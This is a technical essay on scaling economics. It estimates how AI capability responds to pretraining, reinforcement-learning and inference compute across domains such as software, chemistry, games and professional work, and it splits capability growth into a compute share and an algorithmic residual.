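The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* plots METR's time horizons for software tasks against Epoch AI's compute estimates. The slope is 0.69, higher than the 0.45 that Whitfill and colleagues found within model families, which is expected because the sample mixes training recipes. The elasticity may be quite different in other fields. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, predicts different time horizons in research mathematics, computational biology and law.

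### Lower loss without better performance

In some domains, a useful ability can stand still or decline while loss keeps falling. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models on molecules written as strings of symbols. They then used the models to predict molecular properties in 36 tasks. Loss fell whenever they increased model size, data or training time, but the predictions responded differently to each:

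- **Model size:** Larger models, up to 204 million parameters, generally predicted better.
- **Data:** Going from 0.7 to 2.7 billion tokens usually helped. Going on to 5.3 billion brought little gain or made the predictions worse.
- **Training time:** Performance peaked before the model had finished its first pass through the data, so repeated data can't explain the peak.

In the training-time experiment, Sagawa and Kojima also froze the model at each stage and trained only a linear layer on top of it. On 26 of the 36 tasks, predictions tended to get worse as loss fell.

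The elasticity in this domain therefore depends on how a developer spends the extra compute. However, the training-time result comes from an extreme case, a model with 4.87 million parameters for which one pass through the data provided about 8,700 tokens per parameter. A compute-optimal language model uses roughly 20, so this result is not evidence that the elasticity is negative on the compute-optimal frontier.

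Scores on some language benchmarks also fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. Hu and colleagues argue that average loss is a poor guide to such patterns because two models can have the same average loss but do well on different tokens. Their forecasting networks support this. A network given earlier scores and the average probability of the correct token had larger errors on eight of the ten main benchmarks than one given only earlier scores. A network given the probability of each token had smaller errors than the scores-only network on all ten.

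### Images, games and weather

Older studies cover a wider range of domains, but each measures a different output. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that loss on images, video, paired images and text, and mathematical problems each followed a power law plus a constant. They also trained their image models further to classify photographs, and the error rate kept falling smoothly even as the loss on generating images levelled off. Loss therefore understated progress on images, whereas it overstated progress in the chemical models.

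For board games, the usual output is the Elo rating. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites two studies, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) and *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), in which Elo rises in a straight line with log compute in Hex, Pentago and Connect Four. Elo is itself a logarithm:

Elo = 400 · log₁₀(playing strength)

The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. If strength is proportional to C^a, ten times more compute adds 400a rating points, so a gain of 200 points per tenfold increase in compute implies a strength elasticity of 0.5. An elasticity of the rating would mean little, because the rating's zero point is arbitrary, like that of the capability index.

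Greater playing strength also stops being useful at some point. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that chess engines may keep improving for many orders of magnitude of compute, but they can already beat any human.

Thompson and colleagues (2022) studied several fields, including chess, Go and weather forecasting, and found that steady gains took exponential growth in computing power. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so this result means that playing strength follows a power law in computing power. Weather forecast error is not measured on a logarithmic scale, so it falls linearly with the logarithm of computing power.

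Hilton and colleagues (2023) studied reinforcement learning in environments whose scores had no common scale, so they replaced each score with the smallest amount of compute that could reach it. This measure helps to compare model sizes within one environment. But when compute is used as efficiently as possible, the measure's elasticity is 1 in every environment by definition, so it can't show which environment responds most to compute.

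### Professional work

Merali's experiments measure an output closer to economic value. Among consultants, data analysts and managers, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 6.3 percent fall in task time. This is an elasticity of about 0.03 for working speed, with a standard error of about the same size. In an earlier experiment, 300 professional translators did 1,800 tasks. A tenfold increase in compute raised their speed by 12.3 percent, an elasticity of about 0.05, and their earnings per minute by 16.1 percent. Translation looks more responsive to compute, but the estimate for the other professions is so imprecise that the two elasticities could be the same.

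Whether a model worked alone or with a person made a bigger difference. On analytical tasks in the later experiment, expert graders scored the models' own answers 0.51 points higher, on a scale up to seven, for each tenfold increase in compute. People using the same models scored about 4.35 whichever model they had. They improved the answers of weak models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, and worsened those of the strongest, which scored 5 to 6. For these tasks, the elasticity of quality was positive for the models alone but close to zero for people working with them.

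Merali also separated analysis and writing from tasks that required several steps with external tools. Each year of model progress cut the time for the analytical tasks by 10.7 percent and for the tool-based tasks by 4.8 percent, though the 4.8 percent figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. These rates reflect better recipes as well as more compute. Participants had only a chat interface with limited tools, which probably reduced the gains on tool-based work.

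The table converts the main figures to elasticities.

| Domain | Output | Change per tenfold compute | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | accuracy | 12 points | 0.13 at 40 percent accuracy |
| Competition mathematics | accuracy | 17 points | 0.18 at 40 percent accuracy |
| Software tasks | length of task | 5 times longer | 0.69 |
| Translation with AI | speed | 12.3 percent faster | 0.05 |
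| Consulting, data analysis and management with AI | speed | 6.3 percent less time | 0.03 |

All five are historical slopes. Ranking the domains by the last column would be a mistake, because a model's task length and a person's working speed are different kinds of output.

### Why exponents might differ

Roberts and colleagues cite an early study by Hestness and colleagues (2017), in which only changing the task materially changed the scaling exponent. Several theories could explain why.

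The simplest possible reason for elasticity to differ between domains is that the training text covers some better than others. The curves that Mayilvahanan and colleagues fitted between losses on different texts shifted mainly with the training data, and their exponent κ measures how fast a domain improves relative to general text. Coverage has a large effect on the level of loss. In Roberts and colleagues' experiment, adding code to the training text lowered the loss on code by more than moving up to the next compute budget did. But they tested this at only one budget, so the result doesn't show whether coverage changes how fast loss falls with compute.

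Another theory is that models learn common skills before rare ones. In the quantization model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, a network learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful. Suppose the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^(−(1+a)). A model that has learned the n most common skills still lacks all the rarer ones, and adding up their frequencies gives

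remaining loss ∝ n^(−a)

Learning ten times as many skills removes 37 percent of the remaining loss if a is 0.2, and 68 percent if a is 0.5. A domain that uses a few skills most of the time would therefore improve faster with scale. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that in four board games, the frequencies of board positions follow a power law because games branch out from the same opening. It also reports that playing strength at least partly follows power laws. These results are consistent with the theory, but they don't show that one power law causes the other.

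Sharma and Kaplan's theory starts from the effective dimension of the data, the number of independent ways in which examples vary. A network divides this space into small regions and fits a simple function in each. In d dimensions, multiplying the number of regions by ten narrows each one by a factor of only 10^(1/d). If the error is proportional to the fourth power of a region's width, the exponent for model size is 4/d, which is 0.4 for ten dimensions and 0.1 for forty.

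Skill frequencies and effective dimensions are hard to measure in real text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) use two statistics that are easier to obtain: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. Their formula, which has no free parameters, closely matched the exponents they measured on two collections of text, TinyStories and WikiText. It applies to training limited by data, so it doesn't directly give a compute exponent. Applying it to code, law and chemistry would be a good test of whether a domain's text determines its exponent.

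The exponents might also be the same in every domain. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) raises this possibility in its subtitle, "If Exponents Are Fixed, Time to Understand Coefficients". Even then, domains could differ in their irreducible loss and in how loss affects scores. Roberts and colleagues found lower loss on code than on factual questions, which may mean that code has a lower irreducible loss. If so, the same reducible loss would be a larger share of code's total loss, which would therefore have a higher elasticity even with an identical exponent.

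The elasticity also depends on how tasks are structured. If every step has to succeed, small gains in reliability have large effects on long tasks, just as they do on long answers with exact-match scoring. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) develops this idea. If an agent fails at a constant rate h per minute of human working time, it completes a task of length t with probability e^(−ht), and its time horizon, the task length it completes half the time, is 0.69/h. Cutting the failure rate by 0.2 percent lengthens the time horizon by 0.2 percent, however long it already is.

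Longer tasks don't always have more steps, though. METR found that models' success at answering questions about a video hardly depended on its length, probably because answering a question about an hour-long video takes no more steps than answering one about a short clip.

Finally, some answers are much easier to check than others. METR and Ord both note that automatic scoring suits reinforcement learning, so compute spent on that kind of training may help mathematics and programming more than work that an expert has to judge. The way work is checked also affects measured ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents perform substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

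### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to improve AI algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so algorithmic progress could accelerate without the wider economy doing the same.

Let S be the percentage by which the flow of new algorithmic improvements rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by one percent. Algorithmic efficiency accelerates if S is above 1. Broad capability grows at the rate of algorithmic efficiency multiplied by its own elasticity to that efficiency, and this elasticity may change along the way. If s is its superelasticity, broad capability accelerates only if

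S + s > 1

With S = 1.1 and s = −0.2, for example, algorithms would improve at an increasing rate while the growth of broad capability slowed. Cunningham and colleagues think s could be negative if a shortage of data holds back practical abilities. They also call the division a strong simplification. Narrow progress would plausibly include much of mathematics and coding, and could eventually spread to tasks that are harder to check.

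Their calibration nevertheless uses a single elasticity from an index that mixes both kinds of capability, which can hide differences between them. Suppose the index gives them equal weight and rises by 4.8 points per unit of log compute, the within-recipe estimate from the previous section, while narrow capability rises by 7.2 points and broad capability by 2.4. Ten times more compute would then add 17 narrow points and 6 broad ones, whereas the average predicts 11 for both. The threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration would be 14 percent more research effort per narrow point (1 / 7.2) instead of the 21 percent that the average implies.

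The real index probably leans towards narrow capability. Epoch AI lists 59 benchmarks and runs thirteen of them itself. Six of those thirteen are mathematics tests, including four versions of FrontierMath. METR notes that the benchmarks in its comparison of domains mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

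Averaging raw scores instead of using an index introduces a different distortion. The elasticity of the average score is the mean of the domain elasticities, weighted by each domain's score, so domains where models already do well count most. If models score 80 percent in a domain with an elasticity of 0.05 and 10 percent in a domain with an elasticity of 0.6, the average score has an elasticity of only 0.11.

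## Counting compute spent on reinforcement learning and inference

The Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents describe only pretraining. Developers now also use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks, and for inference, which means running the finished model, often with long reasoning before it answers. Each kind of compute has its own elasticity, so how much capability responds to "training compute" depends on which part of the total is growing.

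### A formula with three kinds of compute

Let P be pretraining compute, R reinforcement-learning compute and I the inference compute a model uses on each task. If capability is a function of all three, then for small changes

growth of Y = ε_P·g_P + ε_R·g_R + ε_I·g_I + residual

Each ε is the elasticity with respect to one kind of compute, holding the other two fixed, and each g is the growth of that compute, measured in natural logarithms.

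Growth accounting often has only one figure for training, C = P + R. If w is the share of reinforcement learning in that total, C grows by (1 − w)·g_P + w·g_R. With inference compute and the recipe fixed, dividing the growth of capability by the growth of C gives

elasticity of Y to C = (ε_P·g_P + ε_R·g_R) / ((1 − w)·g_P + w·g_R)

When pretraining and reinforcement learning compute grow at the same rate, the elasticity is ε_P + ε_R. When only pretraining compute grows, it is ε_P / (1 − w), and when only reinforcement learning compute grows, it is ε_R / w. These values are equal only if the developer has split compute optimally, so that an extra unit raises capability equally in either use.

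This example uses invented elasticities of 0.4 for pretraining and 0.1 for reinforcement learning. A developer used 95 units of compute to pretrain its last model and 5 on reinforcement learning, and has 240 units for its next model.

| Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Capability multiplied by | Elasticity to total training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 228 | 5 to 12 | 1.55 | 0.50 |
| 95 to 190 | 5 to 50 | 1.66 | 0.58 |
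| 95 to 235 | 5 (unchanged) | 1.44 | 0.41 |
| 95 (unchanged) | 5 to 145 | 1.40 | 0.38 |

Total compute grows by a factor of 2.4 in every row, but the elasticity ranges from 0.38 to 0.58. The highest value comes from a split close to the best one, which for these elasticities puts a fifth of the compute into reinforcement learning. In the last row, the first 1 percent added to total compute through reinforcement learning raises capability by almost 2 percent. That row still has the lowest elasticity, because the return shrinks as reinforcement learning compute grows by a factor of 29.

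The assumption that reinforcement-learning and pretraining compute grow in proportion fits the first reasoning models poorly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and that OpenAI's reinforcement-learning compute rose more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Epoch AI points out in *How far can reasoning models scale* that growth of tenfold every few months would soon bring reinforcement learning to the frontier of total training compute. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. The sum of the two elasticities is a better approximation for that later period than for the earlier period of faster growth.

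The share w also depends on how researchers measure compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts ten operations per parameter for each token of practice: two to generate it, two to compare the model with a reference copy, and six to update the parameters. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) counts only the six for updating. Switching from six operations to ten multiplies R by a constant, so it leaves ε_R unchanged, but it would raise a 5 percent share to 8 percent. Khatri and colleagues use GPU-hours instead, and in their standard set-up 64 of 80 GPUs only generated text.

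### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues ran the first large study of this kind, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate, S, on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute:

S = S₀ + (A − S₀) / (1 + (R_mid / R)^B)

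S₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, R_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run (excluding the first 1,500) closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. The fit gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and R_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. Three repeats of a smaller run suggested an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling.

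The falling elasticity follows directly from the ceiling. Let q be the share of the possible gain that the model has already made. Differentiating the curve gives

elasticity of the gain (S − S₀) to R = B·(1 − q)

The factor 1 − q shrinks as training uses up the room for improvement, just as the reducible share of the loss does in pretraining. The table applies the formula to the largest run. The last column uses an assumed starting pass rate of 0.25.

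| GPU-hours | Share of possible gain made | Elasticity of the gain | Elasticity of the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 1.34 | 0.33 |
| 10,909 | 50% | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 25,000 | 80% | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 50,000 | 93% | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 98% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

On these numbers, the second 50,000 GPU-hours added only about two percentage points, so the gain was easier to predict than the doubling of compute suggests. The test still ruled out some curves. A power law fitted to the same range gave a ceiling of 1.0, and one fitted from 5,000 hours onwards gave one of 0.74.

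The ceiling remains after switching from the pass rate to the odds, because a pass rate limited to 0.645 limits the odds to about 1.8. A different recipe can raise the ceiling. In an earlier version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised A from 0.610 to 0.645 but more than quadrupled R_mid, so the model with the longer limit did worse until it had trained for a long time. An elasticity measured early in a run can therefore rank two recipes in the wrong order.

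Other studies found no ceiling, mostly because their runs ended too soon to show one. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and fitted a power law to the error rate:

error rate ∝ R^(−k), where k = K / (1 + N₀ / N)

Here N is the number of parameters, and K is the limit that k approaches in very large models. In one fit, K is 0.135 and N₀ is 13.1 billion, so k is 0.05 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.11 for one with 72 billion. At a pass rate of 50 percent, the elasticity of the pass rate equals k. At higher pass rates it is smaller, because the same percentage cut in a smaller error rate adds fewer percentage points to the pass rate. The gains carried over to other mathematics tests, but scores on code and science hardly changed, and some larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

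Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line in log compute. They fitted both to the first 200 training steps of a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the fitted range. Beyond it, a model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Both fits forecast mathematics scores well but were less reliable for code and planning. Cheng and colleagues also cite a straight-line result from Meta for its model Muse Spark, but for scores on the training tasks. Even on a straight line, the elasticity falls as the score rises.

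The longest successful extrapolation comes from *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, in which Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play video games from scratch, so all of the compute went to reinforcement learning. The average game score didn't extrapolate well, so they calculated Elo ratings from simulated tournaments in which the agent with the higher score on the same game instance won. The ratings rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in one game and 224 in the other, and the trend held when extrapolated to as much as a hundred times the compute. On the usual Elo scale, these gains correspond to elasticities of playing strength of 0.60 and 0.56. The contrast between average scores and Elo ratings suggests that some of the irregularity in reinforcement-learning curves comes from the choice of score, as it does with benchmarks, but results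 from two small games are weak evidence for the size of the elasticity in language models.

### Pretraining changes the return to reinforcement learning

The three-compute formula allows ε_R to depend on P, and the best evidence that it does comes from Shen and colleagues. They pretrained small language models on records of human chess games, showed them worked examples of reasoning, and then trained them on chess puzzles by reinforcement learning. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the pass rate followed

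S = f(L) + g(N, D)·(log₁₀ R − log₁₀ R_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, D is the number of pretraining tokens, and R_ref is a fixed reference amount of compute. f rises as the loss falls, so better pretraining raises the whole line. The slope g also rises with pretraining. With ten times more pretraining text, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning produced a gain about 1.7 percentage points larger. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

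When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted it from its model size, text and compute, the typical error was 0.019, or about two percentage points. When they left out all runs of the largest model, with 680 million parameters, the error was 0.048. The second error is probably the better guide to how well the law would predict larger models.

They also used the law to find the best split of a total compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The share for reinforcement learning, w, rose from about 20 percent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 percent for one with 680 million. At the best split, w = ε_R / (ε_P + ε_R), so these shares imply that the elasticity to reinforcement learning was between a quarter and two-fifths of the elasticity to pretraining. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for frontier models.

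### What reasoning models do to the accounts

OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, a model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They based the estimate on an S-shaped curve fitted to the scores of OpenAI's earlier GPT models against pretraining compute. On difficult science questions, they found that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute as it used. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models, their central estimate was a factor of ten, within a range of 1 to 100.

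The estimate rests on few data points and some guesswork about which model each reasoning model was built on. For Anthropic, Ho and Berg had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. They compared the new model with extended thinking on and off, and attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. If they split the gain on a logarithmic scale, each half was a factor of about three.

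Reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to training compute, so a fixed pretraining elasticity explains almost none of the capability gain. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, o1 scores 13.3 points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. At the within-recipe slope of 4.8 points per unit of log compute, 20 percent more compute explains 0.9 of those points. The other 12.4 come from a combination of a new training method, the compute used for it and a much larger inference budget, but they go into the residual, where they look like better pretraining methods.

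Adding ε_R to the formula doesn't fully solve this, because a model with no reinforcement learning has R = 0, and growth from zero to any positive amount is infinite in logarithms. An analyst has to treat the introduction of reasoning training as a change of recipe and use ε_R only for growth after it. Between o1 and o3, the index rose by 4.4 points while reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold, which is at most 1.9 points per unit of log compute if the entire gain came from that growth. The true figure could be lower, because o3 may have started from a better pretrained model. It could also have changed since then. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, the data on reinforcement-learning scaling are thin, and efficiency has likely improved substantially since o1 and o3.

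The same problem affects the yearly trend in Epoch AI's index, which is 14 points a year with reasoning models and 6 without. If pretraining compute grew equally fast in both groups, a fixed elasticity attributes the same gain to compute in each, and the extra 8 points a year all go into the residual. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, since developers moved their best work to reasoning models and the non-reasoning record in this series dates from February 2025. But Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* splits the data by date instead of model type and finds a similar change, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards.

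The gain varies by task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures dominated by mathematics and programming, but found no acceleration on WeirdML, where models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

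### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

A developer can often reach the same score with a smaller training run and more inference. Along a line of constant capability, ε_P·g_P + ε_I·g_I = 0, so

extra inference needed per unit of training saved = ε_P / ε_I

with both amounts in logarithms. A 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that 10 to 100 times more inference can replace about a tenfold increase in training compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives the same range from the other direction: ten times more inference is often worth 3 to 10 times more pretraining. In terms of elasticities, ε_I is between half of ε_P and all of it. Ho and Berg's figures for Claude suggest a slightly lower value. Extended thinking multiplied the model's output by 10 to 20 and was worth about three times more training, which makes ε_I 0.4 to 0.5 times ε_P.

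The rate at which inference substitutes for training compute depends on whether inference is measured in tokens or operations. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models that reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Models in one band of training compute need 111,300 tokens, and models with a tenth of that training compute need 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. But models trained with less compute are usually smaller, so they use less compute per token. If parameters grow as the square root of training compute, the smaller model has about a third of the parameters, and generating 14 times the tokens takes only about 4.5 times the compute.

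No single rate holds over an unlimited range. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes Villalobos and Atkinson's warning that techniques and domains vary too much for precise general numbers. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* puts the useful range at a few orders of magnitude in many cases, with diminishing returns beyond it.

### Why a score needs a stated inference budget

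Inference compute also raises scores, so comparing two models that use different amounts of it mixes its effect with that of training compute. Suppose the elasticity of capability is 0.4 for pretraining compute (ε_P) and 0.3 for inference compute (ε_I). If a new model has four times the pretraining compute of the old one and uses ten times the inference compute per task, its capability is 4^0.4 × 10^0.3 ≈ 3.5 times that of the old model. An analyst who knows only the training compute would calculate an elasticity of 0.90, more than twice the true value of 0.4. Running both models with the same inference compute per task would give the correct value.

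The budget can also change the measured return to training. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning steadily raised the share of puzzles that models solved in one attempt. For the larger models, it hardly changed the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, and more pretraining often raised that share more. Cheng and colleagues often found that after training, success rose in one attempt but fell in 1,024, especially in mathematics, so the sign of ε_R can depend on the number of attempts. However, on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised success from 3.8 to 9.9 percent in one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent in 1,024.

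A standard budget is harder to choose for newer models. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1 benefited from extra reasoning only up to the largest amount used in training. Some recent systems keep improving well beyond that amount, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. To keep a few unusually long tasks from determining the training budget, M, he defines it as the compute per task below which 99 percent of the training compute was spent.

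Two numbers describe how well a system extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of M at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares performance beyond M with the continuation of the earlier curve f:

performance at budget I = f(M) + p·(f(I) − f(M))

Suppose a score rises by 10 points per tenfold increase in inference and reaches 60 at the training budget. With a hundred times that budget, the score would be 80 if p = 1, 70 if p = 0.5 and 60 if p = 0. All three systems would score 60 at the training budget, so testing only at that budget would not reveal the difference.

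Tillman has to infer part of his case, because outsiders don't know how developers distribute compute over training tasks. He thinks developers began to master compute extrapolation only in the past year, and perhaps only in some domains. He expects it to be easiest where a model can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics and cybersecurity. If he is right, a better recipe can raise ε_I at large budgets without changing scores at small ones. Growth accounting at one fixed budget would then miss part of the progress, so developers would have to publish scores at several budgets and the compute used for each.

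## Splitting capability growth into compute and a residual

Larger training runs explain roughly half of the recent growth in the best models' capability, with a range of 33 to 55 percent depending on the slope. The rest is the residual, which is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 6 each year, or by 3.5 to 22 across the same range of slopes. All these figures depend on the assumption that a better training recipe saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Experiments on older architectures suggest that this was false for the biggest advances.

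### A worked decomposition

Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the models that set a new record on their index when they came out. The line rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. For compute, a reasonable figure is growth of 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the range that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Its natural logarithm is 1.50. With the average within-recipe slope of 0.168, one year of growth splits like this:

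0.55 = 0.168 × 1.50 + 0.297

Compute contributes 0.253 units, or 46 percent, and the residual is 0.297. As a compute-equivalent gain, the residual is exp(0.297 / 0.168), or 5.9. The whole calculation fits on one line:

compute-equivalent gain per year = exp(0.55 / k) / 4.5

The numerator is the factor by which compute would have had to grow if recipes had not improved. For the average slope, it is 26. Compute actually grew by a factor of 4.5, and better recipes accounted for the rest.

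| Slope k | Contribution of compute | Compute's share | Residual | Gain per year | Gain reported by Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (Llama 3.1) | 0.18 | 33% | 0.37 | 22 | 20 |
| 0.168 (average) | 0.25 | 46% | 0.30 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.20 (Llama 2) | 0.30 | 55% | 0.25 | 3.5 | 4 |

The last two columns differ slightly because Ho and colleagues calculate b = Y − k log C from each frontier model's own training compute and then measure how fast b rises, rather than assuming a growth rate for compute. With the Llama 3.1 slope, b rises by 0.40 a year instead of 0.37. Rounding also matters, since the printed values of 0.40 and 0.12 would give a gain of 28, not 20.

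The estimate also depends on the choice of models. The central estimate of 6 comes from tracking the most capable models. When Ho and colleagues instead track the models with the highest b at each date, whatever their size, they estimate a gain of about 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

A single yearly average may also hide a change in the growth rate. In Ho and colleagues' data, capability growth appears to accelerate in April 2024, from 0.352 units a year to 0.689. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout and the slope stayed at 0.168, the residual gain rose from 1.8-fold a year to 13-fold, partly because of reasoning models. The date and size of the break are uncertain, since the method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none.

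### Why small errors in the slope become large

Compute's share of growth is proportional to k, so a slope that is 10 percent too low turns 46 percent into 41. The compute-equivalent gain is much more sensitive. Differentiating its logarithm gives

d log(gain) / d log k = −0.55 / k

This is −3.3 at the average slope. A slope 10 percent too low overstates the gain by 44 percent, and a slope 10 percent too high understates it by 26 percent. Capability rises slowly with compute, so a small difference in capability corresponds to a large difference in compute, and a lower slope makes that difference in compute larger.

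The other inputs matter less. If g_Y and g_C are the yearly growth of capability and of log compute, and their errors are independent of the error in k, then approximately

var(log gain) = (g_Y / k²)²·var(k) + (1 / k)²·var(g_Y) + var(g_C)

The spread of the three family slopes gives their average a standard error of about 0.024. Combining this with the interval for capability growth and a range of 4 to 5 for compute growth gives the log of the gain a standard error of 0.58, so the 95 percent range for the gain is about 2 to 18 a year. Uncertainty in the slope accounts for two-thirds of the variance, capability growth for a third, and compute growth for about 1 percent. Ho and colleagues report a wider range of 1 to 50, which seems wise because there are only three slopes to average.

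An analyst also has to take the slope and the growth rate from the same version of the index. The refitted public index has a within-recipe slope of 4.8 points, while the original growth rate of 0.55 units a year converts to 13.1 public points. Combining them gives a gain of 3.4 instead of 5.9, only because the refit spread weak models further apart. Using the pooled slope of 0.22 would also lower the gain, to 2.7.

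If the slope is half as large above 10²⁵ FLOP, as the earlier evidence suggests it may be, then k = 0.084, compute's share falls to 23 percent, and the gain rises to 155-fold a year. That gain mostly reflects how little an old recipe benefits from extra compute at that scale, not a 155-fold improvement in research. The residual in index units rises only from 0.30 to 0.42, so it is the steadier number to quote.

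Some uses of the residual are less fragile than the gain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, the growth of algorithmic efficiency (the logarithm of the gain) is multiplied by the elasticity of capability to that efficiency. If algorithms act like extra compute, this elasticity is k, and

k × log(gain) = g_Y − k·g_C

The right side is the residual in index units, so most of the error cancels. Suppose research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. For slopes of 0.12, 0.168 and 0.20, the threshold is then 12.5, 15.5 and 18.5 percent more research effort per public index point, respectively. The gains for these slopes differ by a factor of six, but the highest threshold is only about 50 percent above the lowest. The error doesn't cancel this way in Cunningham and colleagues' own calibration, because they take the slope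 and the rate of algorithmic progress from separate studies.

### Experiments on scale-dependent algorithms

All of this uses one slope for every recipe. Ho and colleagues say plainly that this is an assumption, and that they lacked the data to test it. If a new recipe has a different slope, then

log(gain) = [(k_new − k_old)·log C + b_new − b_old] / k_old

If the new line is steeper, the saving grows as a power of compute, C. An algorithm whose saving grows this way is called scale-dependent, and one that saves the same proportion of compute in every run is called scale-independent.

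Gundlach and colleagues tested for this by trying to explain an earlier result. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and others estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given loss fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations, removing one innovation at a time from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats.

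The individual gains were modest. Normalising the signals before each layer instead of after it cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. The factor was 1.67 for the AdamW optimiser over plain gradient descent, 1.44 for rotary position encodings (which tell the model each token's position), and 1.17 for a newer activation function. Learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5 percent. Together, the innovations tested cut compute by less than a factor of ten.

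Multiplying the gains from separate ablations also overstates progress. By that method, reverting four of these changes together should have increased the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but the actual factor was only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component performs worse in a modern model than it did alongside other components of its time. Comparing complete recipes is therefore a better way to measure progress than listing the gain from each innovation.

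They then compared whole scaling curves for transformers and for the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time. With an assumed irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, reducible loss fell as C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives

gain ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The advantage was 7.9 for transformers trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. By contrast, a transformer with four older components had an exponent of 0.089, so replacing them with newer ones hardly changed the exponent.

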